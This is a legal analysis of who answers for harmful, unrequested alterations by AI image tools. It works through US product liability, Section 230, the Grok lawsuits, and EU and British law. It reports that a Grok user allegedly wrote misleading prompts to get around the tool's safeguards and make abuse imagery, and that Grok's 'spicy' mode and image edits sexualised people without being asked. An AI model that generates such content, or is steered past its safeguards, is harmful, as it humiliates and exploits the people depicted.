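On 14 July 2026, xAI sued a South Carolina man in federal court in Texas, alleging that he had used Grok to create child sexual abuse material. He had been arrested in February on charges of sexually exploiting minors. Brittain (2026), in *Musk’s xAI sues Grok user over sexualized ‘deepfakes’*, described the case as one of the first an AI company has brought against one of its own users over explicit material.

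xAI alleges that the man opened several accounts and turned non-sexual photographs into explicit images without the subjects' knowledge or consent, as Maruf reported for CNN. The complaint calls Grok a "neutral tool, subject to user control" and accuses him of designing misleading prompts to get around its safeguards, according to Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok*. Techdirt reported that xAI also wants him to cover the cost of lawsuits that his alleged victims bring against the company. Techdirt objected that Elon Musk had himself encouraged the trend of using Grok to put people in bikinis. And as Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, noted, xAI is defending itself in several other courts against claims that the developer should answer for what its users make.

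If the allegations are true, the man meets every condition for blame. He chose the photographs, knew what he was asking for and could have stopped at any point. xAI may still be at fault for weak safeguards, but that wouldn't make him any less responsible.

The organiser's case is different because he asked only for a taller picture. Calling the tool neutral and subject to user control would not help the company, because he didn't control the change to the neckline. xAI can point to the prompts it says the man wrote, but a log of the organiser's edit would show only a taller frame and no prompt. A company that wants to blame a user for an alteration should be able to produce a log of the edit.

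## Is a harmful default a defective product under US law?

Even if the organiser should have noticed the neckline, the speaker may have a claim against the company behind the tool. Under US product liability law, which varies by state, she would try to show that the tool was defective. No US court appears to have decided such a claim about an unrequested alteration, so we have to work from older cases about machines, newer ones about apps and chatbots, and the unfinished lawsuits over Grok.

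### Three kinds of defect

The American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and scholars, defined three kinds of defect in its *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts: Products Liability* (1998), which many courts follow. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, as when a bottle leaves the factory with a crack. It has a design defect if the design itself, shared by every copy, creates a foreseeable risk that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced. It has a warning defect if it lacks reasonable instructions or warnings about a foreseeable risk.

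A harmful default is mostly a matter of design, because everyone who uses the organiser's tool gets the same ticked box and the same model, with its tendency to draw plunging necklines. The pictures vary, but the tool has the same fault every time someone uses it.

Lawyers sometimes claim a manufacturing defect as well as a design defect, because the person suing then doesn't have to propose a safer design. Berger Montague's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed against xAI for a South Carolina woman, includes both claims as alternatives. The speaker could argue that the company intended a matching shirt and that her picture was a defective unit, but the company supplied the organiser with a tool, and his copy worked like everybody else's. The argument would be stronger if a faulty update had reached only some users.

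She could also reasonably argue that the company should have warned the organiser that the tool had invented everything below the collar. But a warning wouldn't necessarily protect the company from liability, because under the Restatement, a company that could reasonably have adopted a safer design usually can't rely on a warning that leaves a significant risk in place. The speaker would also never see a warning given to the organiser.

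### What an ordinary user would expect

Courts use two main tests for design defects. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in normal or foreseeable use. Someone who uses an AI tool to make a headshot taller expects it to fill in more of the shirt. Jurors wouldn't need expert testimony to know that resizing a photo shouldn't add visible underwear, or that replacing the background shouldn't lighten a person's skin.

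The company could reply that people know generative AI makes things up, and that the tool shows them the results so they can reject the bad ones. A long-standing problem with the consumer expectations test is that a notorious product can pass because nobody expects it to be safe, so each news story about a tool that undresses women strengthens the company's reply. The test is also hard to apply to vague presets, since ordinary users may have no settled idea of what "enhance" or "spicy" will do.

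In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), California's Supreme Court limited the consumer expectations test to cases where everyday experience tells people how safe a product should be. The test probably applies when an image tool adds visible underwear to a photo on a conference poster, but it may not apply when the tool draws a neckline two centimetres too low, especially if the dispute is about what a diffusion model could have done with a tightly cropped photo.

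### Comparing the tool with a safer one

Under the other test, risk-utility, a court weighs a design's risks against its benefits and considers what a safer version would have cost. Under the Restatement, the plaintiff generally has to identify a reasonable alternative design. But in California, since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once a plaintiff shows that the design caused her injury, the company must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. That would help the speaker, who can't look inside the model.

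The most direct alternative is a clothing-preserving fill. The software would continue any visible garment and, if only a collar were visible, add a buttoned shirt. It would sometimes cover too much, for example by giving a high collar to a woman in an evening dress. That is still an unrequested alteration, but it's much less likely to humiliate her.

An output check would be easier to add to an existing tool. A second program would check the invented area for underwear, bare midriffs or low necklines, and make the model regenerate the image if it found any. Berger Montague alleges that Google and OpenAI already use image classifiers to block prohibited pictures before users see them, and that xAI either didn't use one or didn't use it effectively. If Google and OpenAI do this, their practice helps to show that checking is feasible. But a nudity filter would pass most plunging necklines,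 so the speaker would need evidence that a stricter check works without rejecting ordinary summer dresses.

The company could also show the original and the result side by side, at full size, with the invented area shaded. This costs little and might have been enough for the organiser. But it still depends on him looking, and a court could regard it as just a warning.

The speaker has to show that the design she proposes would probably have prevented her harm. The closest published evidence is about a different problem, changes in a person's apparent race. Researchers reduced those changes by describing the person to the model.

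#### A worked example

These invented figures illustrate the risk-utility test. Suppose a tool expands 10 million portraits a month and sexualises 0.2% of them. Users publish 5% of the sexualised pictures, and each published picture causes $500 of harm. An output check costs $0.001 per edit and, for simplicity, is assumed to catch every sexualised picture.

The tool produces 20,000 sexualised pictures a month, and users publish 1,000 of them, causing $500,000 of harm. The check would cost $10,000. Per edit, the comparison is:

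0.002 × 0.05 × $500 = $0.05 of harm, against $0.001 for the check

Judge Learned Hand proposed the same kind of comparison for negligence in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). His formula requires a defendant to take a precaution if it costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the harm's size. Here the harm is 50 times the cost, so a company without the check would struggle to defend its design.

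The table shows what happens if each assumption becomes ten times less favourable to the check while the others stay the same. It also shows the point at which the check would cost as much as the harm it prevents.

| Assumption | Starting value | Monthly harm prevented and cost of check, if ten times less favourable | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portraits expanded per month | 10 million | $50,000 and $1,000 | None |
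| Share sexualised | 0.2% | $50,000 and $10,000 | 0.004% |
| Share of those published | 5% | $50,000 and $10,000 | 0.1% |
| Harm per published picture | $500 | $50,000 and $10,000 | $10 |
| Share the check catches | 100% | $50,000 and $10,000 | 2% |
| Cost of check per edit | $0.001 | $500,000 and $100,000 | $0.05 |

The check is still worth its cost after any one of these changes, but it may not be after several smaller ones together. If the tool sexualises 0.05% of portraits, users publish 1% of those, and each published image does $100 of harm, the total monthly harm falls to $5,000, half the cost of the check.

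The number of portraits doesn't affect whether the check is worth running, because the harm and the running cost rise together, but it does matter if the check is expensive to build. A check that cost $1 million to develop would pay for itself in about two months at 10 million portraits a month, but would take 17 years at 100,000 a month. A small company could therefore have a defence that a large one lacks, unless it could buy the check from someone else.

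False alarms could matter more than computing costs. Suppose the check wrongly flags 10% of the harmless pictures, and each false alarm wastes a minute of a user's time, worth 50 cents. That adds $499,000 a month, and the check is no longer worth its cost. With a 1% false alarm rate, the added cost is about $50,000, and the check is still clearly worth it. So a company that rejected a check because it annoyed users might be right, but it should be able to produce the false alarm rate.

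The $500 figure is the most debatable, because some people would laugh at the altered picture while others might lose work over it. A jury would also consider only the harm to the speaker, not the average across 1,000 people, so it might value that harm at far more than $500 or decide that it was trivial.

### Why the speaker can sue

The speaker didn't buy or use the tool, but that doesn't prevent a product liability claim. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), California's Supreme Court allowed bystanders to sue the maker of a defective car. The court reasoned that bystanders deserve more protection than buyers, if anything, because buyers can inspect a product or choose another one. New York's highest court also allowed a bystander's claim in *Codling v. Paglia* (1973).

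This reasoning applies well to the depicted person. The organiser could have switched tools or studied the preview, but the speaker first saw the picture on the poster. The company could also easily foresee that a tool for expanding portraits might harm the people in them. The organiser's carelessness might reduce the company's share of the damages, but it wouldn't make the speaker too remote from the product to bring a claim.

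### When the protection exists but is switched off

If the company had built the output check but left it off by default, with the switch in a settings menu, it could argue that the organiser chose to go without it. Courts have dealt with this argument in cases about optional safety equipment on machines.

The leading New York case is *Scarangella v. Thomas Built Buses* (1999). A school bus reversed into Concetta Scarangella, a driver, in her employer's yard. The manufacturer had offered a reversing alarm as an option, but the employer had decided not to buy it, partly because the noise would bother the neighbours. The court ruled for the manufacturer and held that a product sold without optional safety equipment is not defective if three conditions are met. The buyer must know the product well and actually know that the equipment is available. The product must have normal uses in which it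 is not unreasonably dangerous without the equipment. The buyer must also be able to weigh the benefits and risks of going without it for their planned use.

New York's highest court has kept the rule but still lets some cases go to a jury. In *Passante v. Agway Consumer Products* (2009), a worker fell at a loading dock that lacked an optional device for holding trucks in place, and the court left the question of defect to a jury. In *Fasolas v. Bobcat of New York* (2019), a man died when a small tree entered the open cab of a rented loader. The manufacturer sold an optional door kit that might have protected him. The court held that the rule can apply to rented machines and ordered a new trial because the jury hadn't received proper instructions on it.

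The organiser's company would struggle to meet the first condition. The bus company's president knew about the alarm, but the organiser may never have opened the settings menu. A newsroom that had discussed the check and rejected it would be much more like the bus company. So would a software developer who read about OpenAI's option for preserving facial features and left it on low, although the people who later used the developer's app wouldn't know about that choice.

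The second condition is easier for the company to meet, because expanding a photo of an empty beach doesn't require a clothing check. But unlike a bus alarm, which can't detect whether anyone is standing behind the bus, software can detect whether a picture contains a person and run the check only when it does.

On the third condition, the organiser knows that the picture is for a poster, but he doesn't know whether the tool adds low necklines to one portrait in ten or one in ten thousand, which the company can measure. The bus company also had a good reason to decline the alarm, while few users would have any reason to decline a check that they wouldn't notice and that costs a tenth of a cent. Many people leave preselected options alone, so a protection that is off by default will stay off for most users, and that can hardly be called their choice.

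One part of *Scarangella* still counts against the speaker. Scarangella lost because her employer had decided against the alarm, even though the decision wasn't hers. A depicted person therefore can't defeat the rule just by showing that she had no say.

Other states have been less willing to let the buyer decide. In *Bexiga v. Havir Manufacturing* (1972), New Jersey's Supreme Court refused to let the maker of a punch press leave the addition of a guard to the "haphazard conduct of the ultimate purchaser". That reasoning fits software even better, because the image tool's maker could switch on the protection for every user at once.

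### Is an image tool a product?

These cases help the speaker only if the tool counts as a product. The Restatement defines a product as tangible personal property, but it also includes other things, such as electricity, if people buy and use them in a similar way. An image editor distributed in the same form to millions of people arguably qualifies. Technology companies prefer to call their software a service, because strict product liability doesn't apply to services. OpenAI has described ChatGPT in court as a "software based service", according to the National Law Review.

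The best-known AI ruling is in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which a mother brought after her 14-year-old son became obsessed with a chatbot and killed himself. The company argued that its chatbot was software, not a tangible good. A federal court in Florida denied the company's motion to dismiss on 21 May 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*.

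Lawyers disagree about how much the court decided. According to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), the court explicitly rejected the company's categorical argument about software. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* takes the narrower view that the product question remained open, and adds that the parties settled before the court reached the merits. The narrower view is safer because the judge was ruling on a motion to dismiss, and she treated the app as a product only so far as the claims concerned defects in the app, not ideas or expressions within it.

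That distinction could be central to the speaker's case. The company could argue that a neckline in a picture is expression, like a sentence from a chatbot. But nobody meant to express anything by it, and the organiser only wanted a taller picture. The speaker would have a stronger complaint about the missing check, the ticked box or the unlabelled preview than about the picture itself. The National Law Review reported that the *Garcia* court also wasn't prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was speech under the First Amendment. A company therefore can't assume that the Constitution protects whatever its model generates.

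Rulings about social media are mixed. A California state judge dismissed the product claims against several platforms because she found that the usual tests for a defective product couldn't be applied to them. She let the negligence claims proceed, Benesch reported. According to DLA Piper (2024), the court in related federal cases partly rejected the platforms' "all or nothing" argument that they weren't products, and allowed some claims about defective design and missing warnings.

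In *Bogard v. TikTok* (2025), another federal judge dismissed product claims against YouTube and TikTok. According to Dechert, the parents who sued had not clearly identified the product or the defect, and the judge didn't consider content moderation a matter for product liability. The parents amended their complaint, and the court dismissed it again (*Order Granting Defendants' Joint Motion to Dismiss Amended Complaint*). The speaker would therefore have a stronger claim by alleging that "this version of the expand tool had no check on invented clothing" than by alleging that "the AI sexualised me".

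Claims about design can also succeed at trial. In March 2026 a jury in a social media case against Meta awarded $6 million, half of it in punitive damages, according to Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence*. Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation* reports that a court later denied Meta's request to overturn the verdict, and that Meta said it expected to win on appeal.

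### Does Section 230 protect the company?

Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996), courts can't treat an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. This is why someone defamed by a social media post usually has to sue the person who wrote it, not the platform. In September 2026 a federal judge applied the same law to third-party scam apps in Google's app store and dismissed a proposed class action, but let the plaintiffs revise it. Law360 reported the ruling in *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*.

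The invented neckline is different because the company's own model made it. Under Section 230, anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information counts as one of its providers. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a federal appeals court held that a website loses its protection for content if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. The face and collar that the organiser supplied did not humiliate the speaker.

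A company could argue under Section 230 that the user created the image and the model was a neutral tool. That argument is stronger when the user types "remove her clothes", because the harmful idea is the user's. When nobody requested the alteration, the harmful part comes only from the tool, so people harmed by these alterations may have the best answer to a Section 230 defense.

Another reply is that the claim concerns the company's design, not its role as a publisher. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the parents of young men who died in a high-speed crash sued over a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed. A federal appeals court let the case proceed because the parents blamed the filter's design, not anyone's post. The court in the trial against Meta also distinguished harm caused by design features from harm caused by content. This distinction fits the speaker's case less well because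 her harm comes from what the picture shows. She therefore needs to argue that the tool itself made the content.

Courts haven't settled how Section 230 applies to generative AI. The *Garcia* court didn't address it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability*. The law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote in April 2026 that AI developers may be more exposed to design defect claims than to the kind Section 230 usually blocks.

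### Humiliation without physical injury

The speaker's biggest obstacle may be the type of harm. Strict product liability mainly covers physical injury and property damage. Courts are reluctant to award damages for emotional distress alone. Even in negligence cases, many states require a physical injury, a narrow escape from one, or some special relationship. *Garcia* involved a death and *Lemmon* a fatal crash, but a humiliated speaker may have suffered no injury or illness.

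Courts set this limit because distress is easier to exaggerate than a broken leg, and because a company could otherwise face claims from huge numbers of people with minor complaints. Those reasons are weaker here, since the speaker can show the court both pictures and only the person depicted would have a claim. If the stress made her ill, she would have a more conventional injury. Some states also allow claims for serious distress without physical harm in limited situations. But a judge who applied the usual rule would probably dismiss her product claim.

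In the worked example, the $10,000 check is clearly worthwhile for society because the harm is $500,000 a month. But if the depicted people can't recover damages for any of that harm, the company pays no damages for skipping the check.

The South Carolina woman's case in Berger Montague's complaint may test whether a claim for defective design can cover losses without physical injury. She says Grok altered a fully clothed photo of her to show her in a revealing bikini. She lists severe distress and about five hours of unpaid time off work, but no physical injury. A ruling that these losses count would be very useful to the speaker.

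### Other claims

A negligence claim does not depend on whether software is a product, as the California social media cases showed. The speaker would have to prove that the company failed to take reasonable care, for example by ignoring earlier complaints about women's clothes. The usual limits on claims for emotional distress would still apply.

Defamation and privacy claims cover injuries to reputation and dignity, so the type of harm is less of an obstacle. In a defamation claim, the speaker would argue that the poster made a false statement of fact by presenting her as having posed in that neckline, and that this damaged her reputation. An image showing her in underwear would support a stronger claim than one showing a slightly open shirt, because many people choose to wear low necklines without hurting their reputations. Lightening her skin also misrepresents her, but it would rarely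 count as damage to someone's reputation.

A person can sue for false light when publicity misrepresents them in a way a reasonable person would find highly offensive. This could cover a lightened face or an erased scar. However, the person suing usually has to show that the publisher knew the picture was false or recklessly ignored that possibility, and the organiser just didn't look carefully. Some states, including New York and Texas, don't recognise the claim.

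Both claims are also stronger against whoever published the picture. The tool's maker showed the neckline only to the organiser, who then showed it to everyone else. But on X, Grok posted the altered pictures publicly from its own account, so Berger Montague can accuse xAI of both creating and spreading them.

Consumer protection laws prohibit unfair or deceptive business practices. If a company promised that its image editor never changed faces, and the editor did change them, a state could sue without any depicted person having to prove an injury. The speaker might have trouble suing, because in some states only a customer can bring such a claim and she bought nothing.

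#### The Take It Down Act

The federal Take It Down Act (2025) covers little of this subject. The Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish certain intimate images without consent, including realistic AI-made ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The removal duty became enforceable in May 2026, as the Washington State Attorney General's Office had noted when it and other states pressed xAI to honour such requests.

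Under the Act, an intimate image shows sexually explicit conduct, sexual fluids, an uncovered pubic area, genitals or anus, or a woman's uncovered nipples. The definition doesn't cover a plunging neckline, a visible bra, a bare midriff or lightened skin. The removal duty applies to platforms that host users' content, so it wouldn't cover a printed poster or a television broadcast. The Act also doesn't give the depicted person a right to sue for damages.

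Even the bikini picture in the California case probably isn't intimate enough for the Act to cover, although Berger Montague quotes a member of Congress as saying that the Act "was written to stop" exactly this abuse. The woman says X took three days to remove the picture.

States have also passed their own laws. In September 2026 a federal judge refused to block Minnesota's ban on sexually explicit AI deepfakes, which Elon Musk's company had challenged with support from the US Justice Department, according to Raw Story's *Elon Musk suffers setback in crusade to take on law banning sexually* (2026). A ban on explicit images would not cover most unrequested alterations.

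### The lawsuits over Grok

People whom Grok depicted have sued xAI, which has since renamed itself SpaceX Super Intelligence, in several courts. Most of their complaints concern pictures that other users deliberately asked for, but the courts may still have to decide whether an image tool is a product and whether humiliation is enough harm for a product liability claim.

#### The class action in California

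Berger Montague filed its proposed class action in federal court on 23 January 2026. By the summer, four people were suing, including a New Jersey man who said he had posted a shirtless photo and found two altered versions the next day, KQED reported.

The complaint makes eleven claims, including defective design, negligence, defamation and invasion of privacy. As alternative designs, Berger Montague lists filtered training data, testing by outside experts, blocked prompts, stricter hidden instructions and checks on finished images. The firm also says xAI could have stopped Grok from posting the pictures publicly or let it delete them on request. It asserts that each of the main safeguards would have prevented the pictures entirely, but the evidence in the complaint does not support that much certainty, because safeguards of this kind usually miss some cases.

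Two of the allegations concern defaults more directly. Berger Montague says that Grok's "spicy" mode almost always showed women topless, even when the user hadn't asked for nudity. It also quotes Grok's published instructions, under which the model has "no restrictions on adult sexual content" unless other instructions override this. If the quotation is complete, xAI put this default in writing, which would make it far easier to prove than a tendency a model had learned from stock photos.

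In the rulings reported so far, the judge has decided procedural questions, not whether Grok was defective or whether xAI has to pay anyone. In July, he allowed the plaintiffs to keep their names secret because he found their fears of retaliation reasonable (Kim, 2026, *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*). In late September, he declined to pause the case or move it to Texas (Law360, *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*).

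*Elon Musk's xAI sued again* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) lists defective design and failure to warn among the claims in Ashley St. Clair's separate case against xAI, which began in New York in January 2026. In August, xAI was still asking a Texas court to let its own suit against her proceed, according to Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*.

#### Virginia, Oregon and "spicy mode"

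On 23 November 2026 the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued xAI, X and SpaceX under their states' consumer protection laws. Baltimore had brought a similar case in March, seeking penalties and a court order under its own ordinance (City of Baltimore, *Complaint*, 2026).

Virginia alleges that the companies removed standard safeguards to attract users to Grok and marketed a "spicy mode" built to produce nudity (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images made with AI*). It also alleges that they misled the public in January about new limits on editing pictures of real people, because users could still make such edits through Grok's separate app and website. Virginia wants $2,500 for each wilful violation, the profits from the alleged violations and an order against further ones. Oregon's request is similar. The state accuses the companies of promoting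 X and Grok as safe while failing to prevent sexualised images of people who hadn't consented (Oregon Department of Justice, 2026, *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok*).

According to Rankin, the company replied that it had promptly tightened its protections after "bad actors" found ways to misuse Grok, and that it takes action against users who try to get around them. This answers the complaints about typed requests to undress someone better than the one about "spicy mode", because a user who picks a preset that the company built and advertised isn't getting around its protections.

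The states have some advantages over the speaker. They can base their claims on what the companies told the public, so they may not need to prove that Grok is a product, and they don't have to show that a particular person was physically injured. They also have the resources to demand internal test results, which might reveal how often the preset produced nudity nobody had asked for. But the penalties would go to the states, and it would be harder to accuse a company of deception if it had made no promises about its expand tool.

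## How do European and British law treat a harmful default?

If the speaker lived in the European Union, she would have little difficulty showing that the organiser's image tool is a product, because new EU rules expressly cover software. US courts still disagree on this question. The type of harm would again be a problem, because the rules don't provide compensation for humiliation alone. She would probably have to rely on data protection law or a right over her own image.

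### The Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) requires manufacturers to pay for certain kinds of damage that their defective products cause, even if the manufacturers were not careless. It replaces a product liability directive from 1985, and each member state has to write it into national law.

Software is a product under the new Directive, whether it runs on the user's computer or in the cloud. The company that develops an AI system counts as its manufacturer. The Directive covers a free tool if the company supplies it as part of its business. Any natural person who suffers the damage can claim, so it doesn't matter that the speaker never bought or used the tool. The company can't use its terms of service to limit what it owes her.

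Information, however, is not a product, and neither is the content of media files, so the company could argue that the poster is only a picture. The speaker would reply that her complaint is about the program that drew the neckline, not about a file she downloaded. That seems right, but no court has yet had the chance to rule on it.

#### When a tool is defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety "that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. Courts must consider what the public at large can expect, not what this organiser expected. They take into account the product's labels and instructions, and how the company could foresee people using it.

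Foreseeable use includes some careless use. The Directive's preamble gives the example of someone losing concentration while operating a machine. A company could just as easily foresee that a busy organiser would glance at a thumbnail and keep the picture. The company also can't avoid liability for a defective product by listing everything that might go wrong, so a notice that "results may vary" wouldn't help it much.

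The speaker would still face two difficulties. First, a rival tool with a better clothing check wouldn't be enough to prove a defect, because the existence of a better product doesn't by itself make another defective. Second, the test concerns safety. According to the preamble, it exists to protect people's health and property, not to ensure that products are fit for use. A tool that draws the wrong shirt may work badly without being unsafe, so she would have to persuade the court that sexualised pictures can damage people's health.

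#### Updates after release

Suppose the tool drew ordinary shirts at release and began drawing plunging necklines because of an update three months later. A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale, but not if the defect comes from software or updates within its control. It keeps control for as long as it can supply updates, so the exception covers almost any image tool that runs on the company's own servers.

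Updates also affect which law applies. The Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive still covers earlier ones, so many of today's image tools will start out under the old rules. But Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) points out that a substantial modification or update may bring an older product under the new rules.

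Unless product safety rules set a different threshold, an update is substantial if it meets two conditions. It must change the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer didn't foresee in its initial risk assessment. It must also change the hazard, add a new one or increase the risk. Replacing the image model behind an expand tool might qualify.

#### Evidence and presumptions

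The speaker would first have to make her claim plausible, perhaps with the two pictures and the organiser's account of what he did. The court could then order the company to disclose relevant evidence if the request was necessary and proportionate. She might ask for the log of the edit, the model version, earlier complaints about women's clothes and any tests of the expand tool. The court could protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who sees a document.

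Countries may differ on how much work a company must do to produce evidence. According to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, Denmark's draft law lets courts order a company to compile new documents from information it already holds, while Finland's does not. Someone suing in Denmark could therefore request a count of complaints even if the company had never made one.

The court must presume that the tool was defective if the company fails to disclose evidence as ordered, or if the speaker shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage. The preamble's example of such a malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. Visible underwear on a conference poster is fairly close to that, but a slightly low neckline isn't.

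Another presumption applies when technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove. The preamble mentions machine learning as one source of such complexity. The speaker would then only have to show that the tool was likely to be defective, and she wouldn't have to explain how the model works. A larger version of Cam Wilson's experiment, with many photos run through the same tool, might be enough. The company could try to rebut any of these presumptions with its own evidence.

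The company could also try to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific knowledge available while it controlled the product. That would be hard to argue about revealing clothes, because Steed and Caliskan described a similar tendency in an image model in 2021. This defence might not be available in Finland, because the draft law there omits it, Inside Privacy reported.

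### Which harms it covers

The European Union's Directive covers only death, personal injury (including medically recognised damage to psychological health), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. Its preamble adds that privacy infringements and discrimination should not "by themselves trigger liability". These limits exclude most of the complaints in the documented cases.

Psychological harm counts only if it affects the person's general state of health and is serious enough that it could require treatment. *The New EU Product Liability Reform* (Michot and Kristensen, 2026) notes that it's unclear which conditions will qualify and whether courts will require a specialist's diagnosis or just a medical certificate. According to Inside Privacy, the Dutch draft doesn't expressly require medical recognition, which might help a speaker who was deeply distressed but never saw a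 doctor.

Michot and Kristensen also describe a May 2023 ruling that looks promising for her, in which France's highest civil court held that the old product liability regime covered non-material losses from damage to someone's reputation. But the new Directive has a closed list of harms that member states can't add to, so French courts may have to abandon that position for newer products.

The argument that an altered photo is corrupted data probably fails too. The rule excludes data used for professional purposes, such as a speaker's headshot, and generative expand usually leaves the original file intact. A selfie on Tinder is personal, but Tinder lets users restore the original. Under the preamble, people who can recover their data for free don't necessarily have a financial loss to claim.

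#### A case like Laraki's

Suppose a speaker in Germany finds in 2027 that an AI image tool has added visible underwear to her photo on a conference poster. The organiser can identify the tool, which went on sale that January. The table shows how the legal result depends on what happens to her next.

| What happens to the speaker | Likely result under the Directive |
|---|---|
| She feels humiliated for several weeks | No compensation, because she has no medically recognised harm |
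| She loses a €2,000 speaking fee | No compensation, because the loss is purely economic |
| The tool has also lightened her skin, and she objects to the bias | No compensation, because discrimination alone doesn't count |
| A doctor diagnoses an anxiety disorder, and she needs therapy and misses work | Therapy costs, lost income and probably an award for suffering, if the court finds a defect that caused the illness |

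The tool is equally faulty in every row. A company could sell it for years without paying anything under these rules if the tool embarrassed people without harming their health.

Even in the last row, the speaker might not win. If she proves a defect, the court must presume that it caused her illness, provided such an illness is typical of that defect. There are few similar cases to show whether sexualised posters typically cause anxiety disorders, so she may need a doctor to connect the two. The organiser's carelessness wouldn't reduce what the company owes her. If another company trained the model, she might be able to sue that company as the maker of a component.

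Elizabeth Laraki would have had to find out which tool had altered her photo before she could sue anyone. Under the new rules, she would have three years to sue, starting from when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. Her right to compensation would normally end ten years after the product went on sale, even if she had not identified the company.

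### How far the member states have got

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass the necessary laws, and some will be late. By 17 August, Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania had adopted theirs and eight other countries had published bills, according to Inside Privacy. Germany's parliament passed a law in October that will cover apps, cloud services and AI systems from 9 December, according to Nicolas (2026) in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*. Januschewsky (2026) wrote in *Neue Produkthaftung* on 4 December that Austria had finished consulting on a draft but its parliament still had no government bill to vote on.

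If a country misses the deadline for putting the Directive into national law, the speaker generally can't enforce it directly against a private company. Austrian courts would then have to interpret Austria's existing 1988 law in line with the Directive, as far as that law's wording allows.

The Directive doesn't bind Great Britain. Michot and Kristensen note that its product liability regime is unchanged, though the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, is consulting on changes. The current rules, in the Consumer Protection Act 1987, cover death, personal injury and damage to property, so they wouldn't help a humiliated speaker either. Northern Ireland must adopt the Directive, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*.

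### Data protection law

The Directive doesn't affect other kinds of claim, including those under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Britain has kept a very similar law. A photo of an identifiable person is personal data, and people can claim compensation for non-material damage such as distress. In *UI v Österreichische Post* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that claimants must prove that a breach of the rules harmed them, but that the harm doesn't have to reach any threshold of seriousness. The speaker would have to prove that the poster distressed her, but not that it made her ill.

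Under the GDPR, personal data must be accurate, and organisations must take every reasonable step to correct or erase data that is inaccurate for its purpose. A poster showing the speaker in a neckline she never wore arguably gives false information about her. The conference could reply that nobody uses a poster as a record of someone's clothes. That reply is weaker if the picture looks like a genuine photo, and weaker still if the tool has removed a scar or lightened her skin, because her scar and skin colour are facts about her body.

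Organisations also have a duty of data protection by design, which requires them to build principles such as accuracy into how they handle data, taking account of the cost, the risks and the available technology. A separate duty, data protection by default, requires them to use only the personal data they need for each specific purpose unless someone chooses otherwise. They also can't make the data available to an unlimited number of people unless the person concerned takes action to allow it.

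The duty about defaults applies most clearly to default settings. Tinder needed its users' photos to show their profiles, but it didn't need to enhance their faces. A European regulator could reasonably ask why that feature was on before the user had chosen it. It could ask the same about Meta's decision to let strangers use the likeness of anyone with a public Instagram account. The change to the speaker's neckline came from the tool's default behaviour rather than a setting, so the duties on accuracy and design are more relevant to her.

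The main weakness of this route is that these duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. Tinder and Meta are controllers of their users' photos. For the poster, the controller is probably the events company that employs the organiser, while the company behind the tool may only be processing the photo on its behalf. The GDPR encourages software makers to design with data protection in mind but doesn't oblige them to do so merely because they made the software. The speaker could therefore have a good claim against the events company but a poor one against the company whose model drew the neckline.

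### Discrimination law

An EU directive adopted in 2000 bans racial discrimination in publicly available goods and services. The ban includes indirect discrimination, where an apparently neutral practice puts people of one ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage without a good enough reason. A dating app that automatically lightened Indian users' skin more than White users' could break this rule even if nobody at the company intended it. A user with test results like those in *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* might persuade a court to make the company prove that it hadn't discriminated.

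A person in the image who isn't the company's customer has a weaker claim, because the company didn't provide her with a service. Claims over sexualised images of women face another problem, because the EU's 2004 directive on sex discrimination in goods and services excludes the content of media and advertising, which could well include a conference poster.

Companies sometimes hesitate to test for racial bias because testing requires sensitive data. Recent changes to the EU's AI Act allow them to use such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct certain biases, according to a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). This provision does not require companies to look for those biases.

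In Britain, someone in Rhiannon Morgan's position might have a claim against her employer. Under the Equality Act 2010, severe disfigurement can count as a disability, and harassment includes unwanted conduct related to a disability that violates someone's dignity, even if nobody intended it to. A tribunal would also consider whether it was reasonable for the conduct to have that effect, and might decide that one careless edit in a newsletter didn't meet the test.

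### Rights over one's own image

Some European countries protect a person's image more directly. In Germany, publishing a recognisable picture of someone generally requires their consent. The speaker agreed to let the conference use her headshot, but that consent hardly covers a version with an invented neckline.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on a subtler alteration in 2005. A business magazine had published a satirical montage that put the head of Ron Sommer, a former chief executive of Deutsche Telekom, on another man's body and slightly distorted his face. The court held that the right of personality protects people against manipulated photos that viewers would take for authentic. This protection would cover an erased scar as well as a lowered neckline, and it doesn't depend on the picture being sexual or unflattering. But German courts award money only for serious violations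 of this right, so the speaker might get only an order to stop using the poster.

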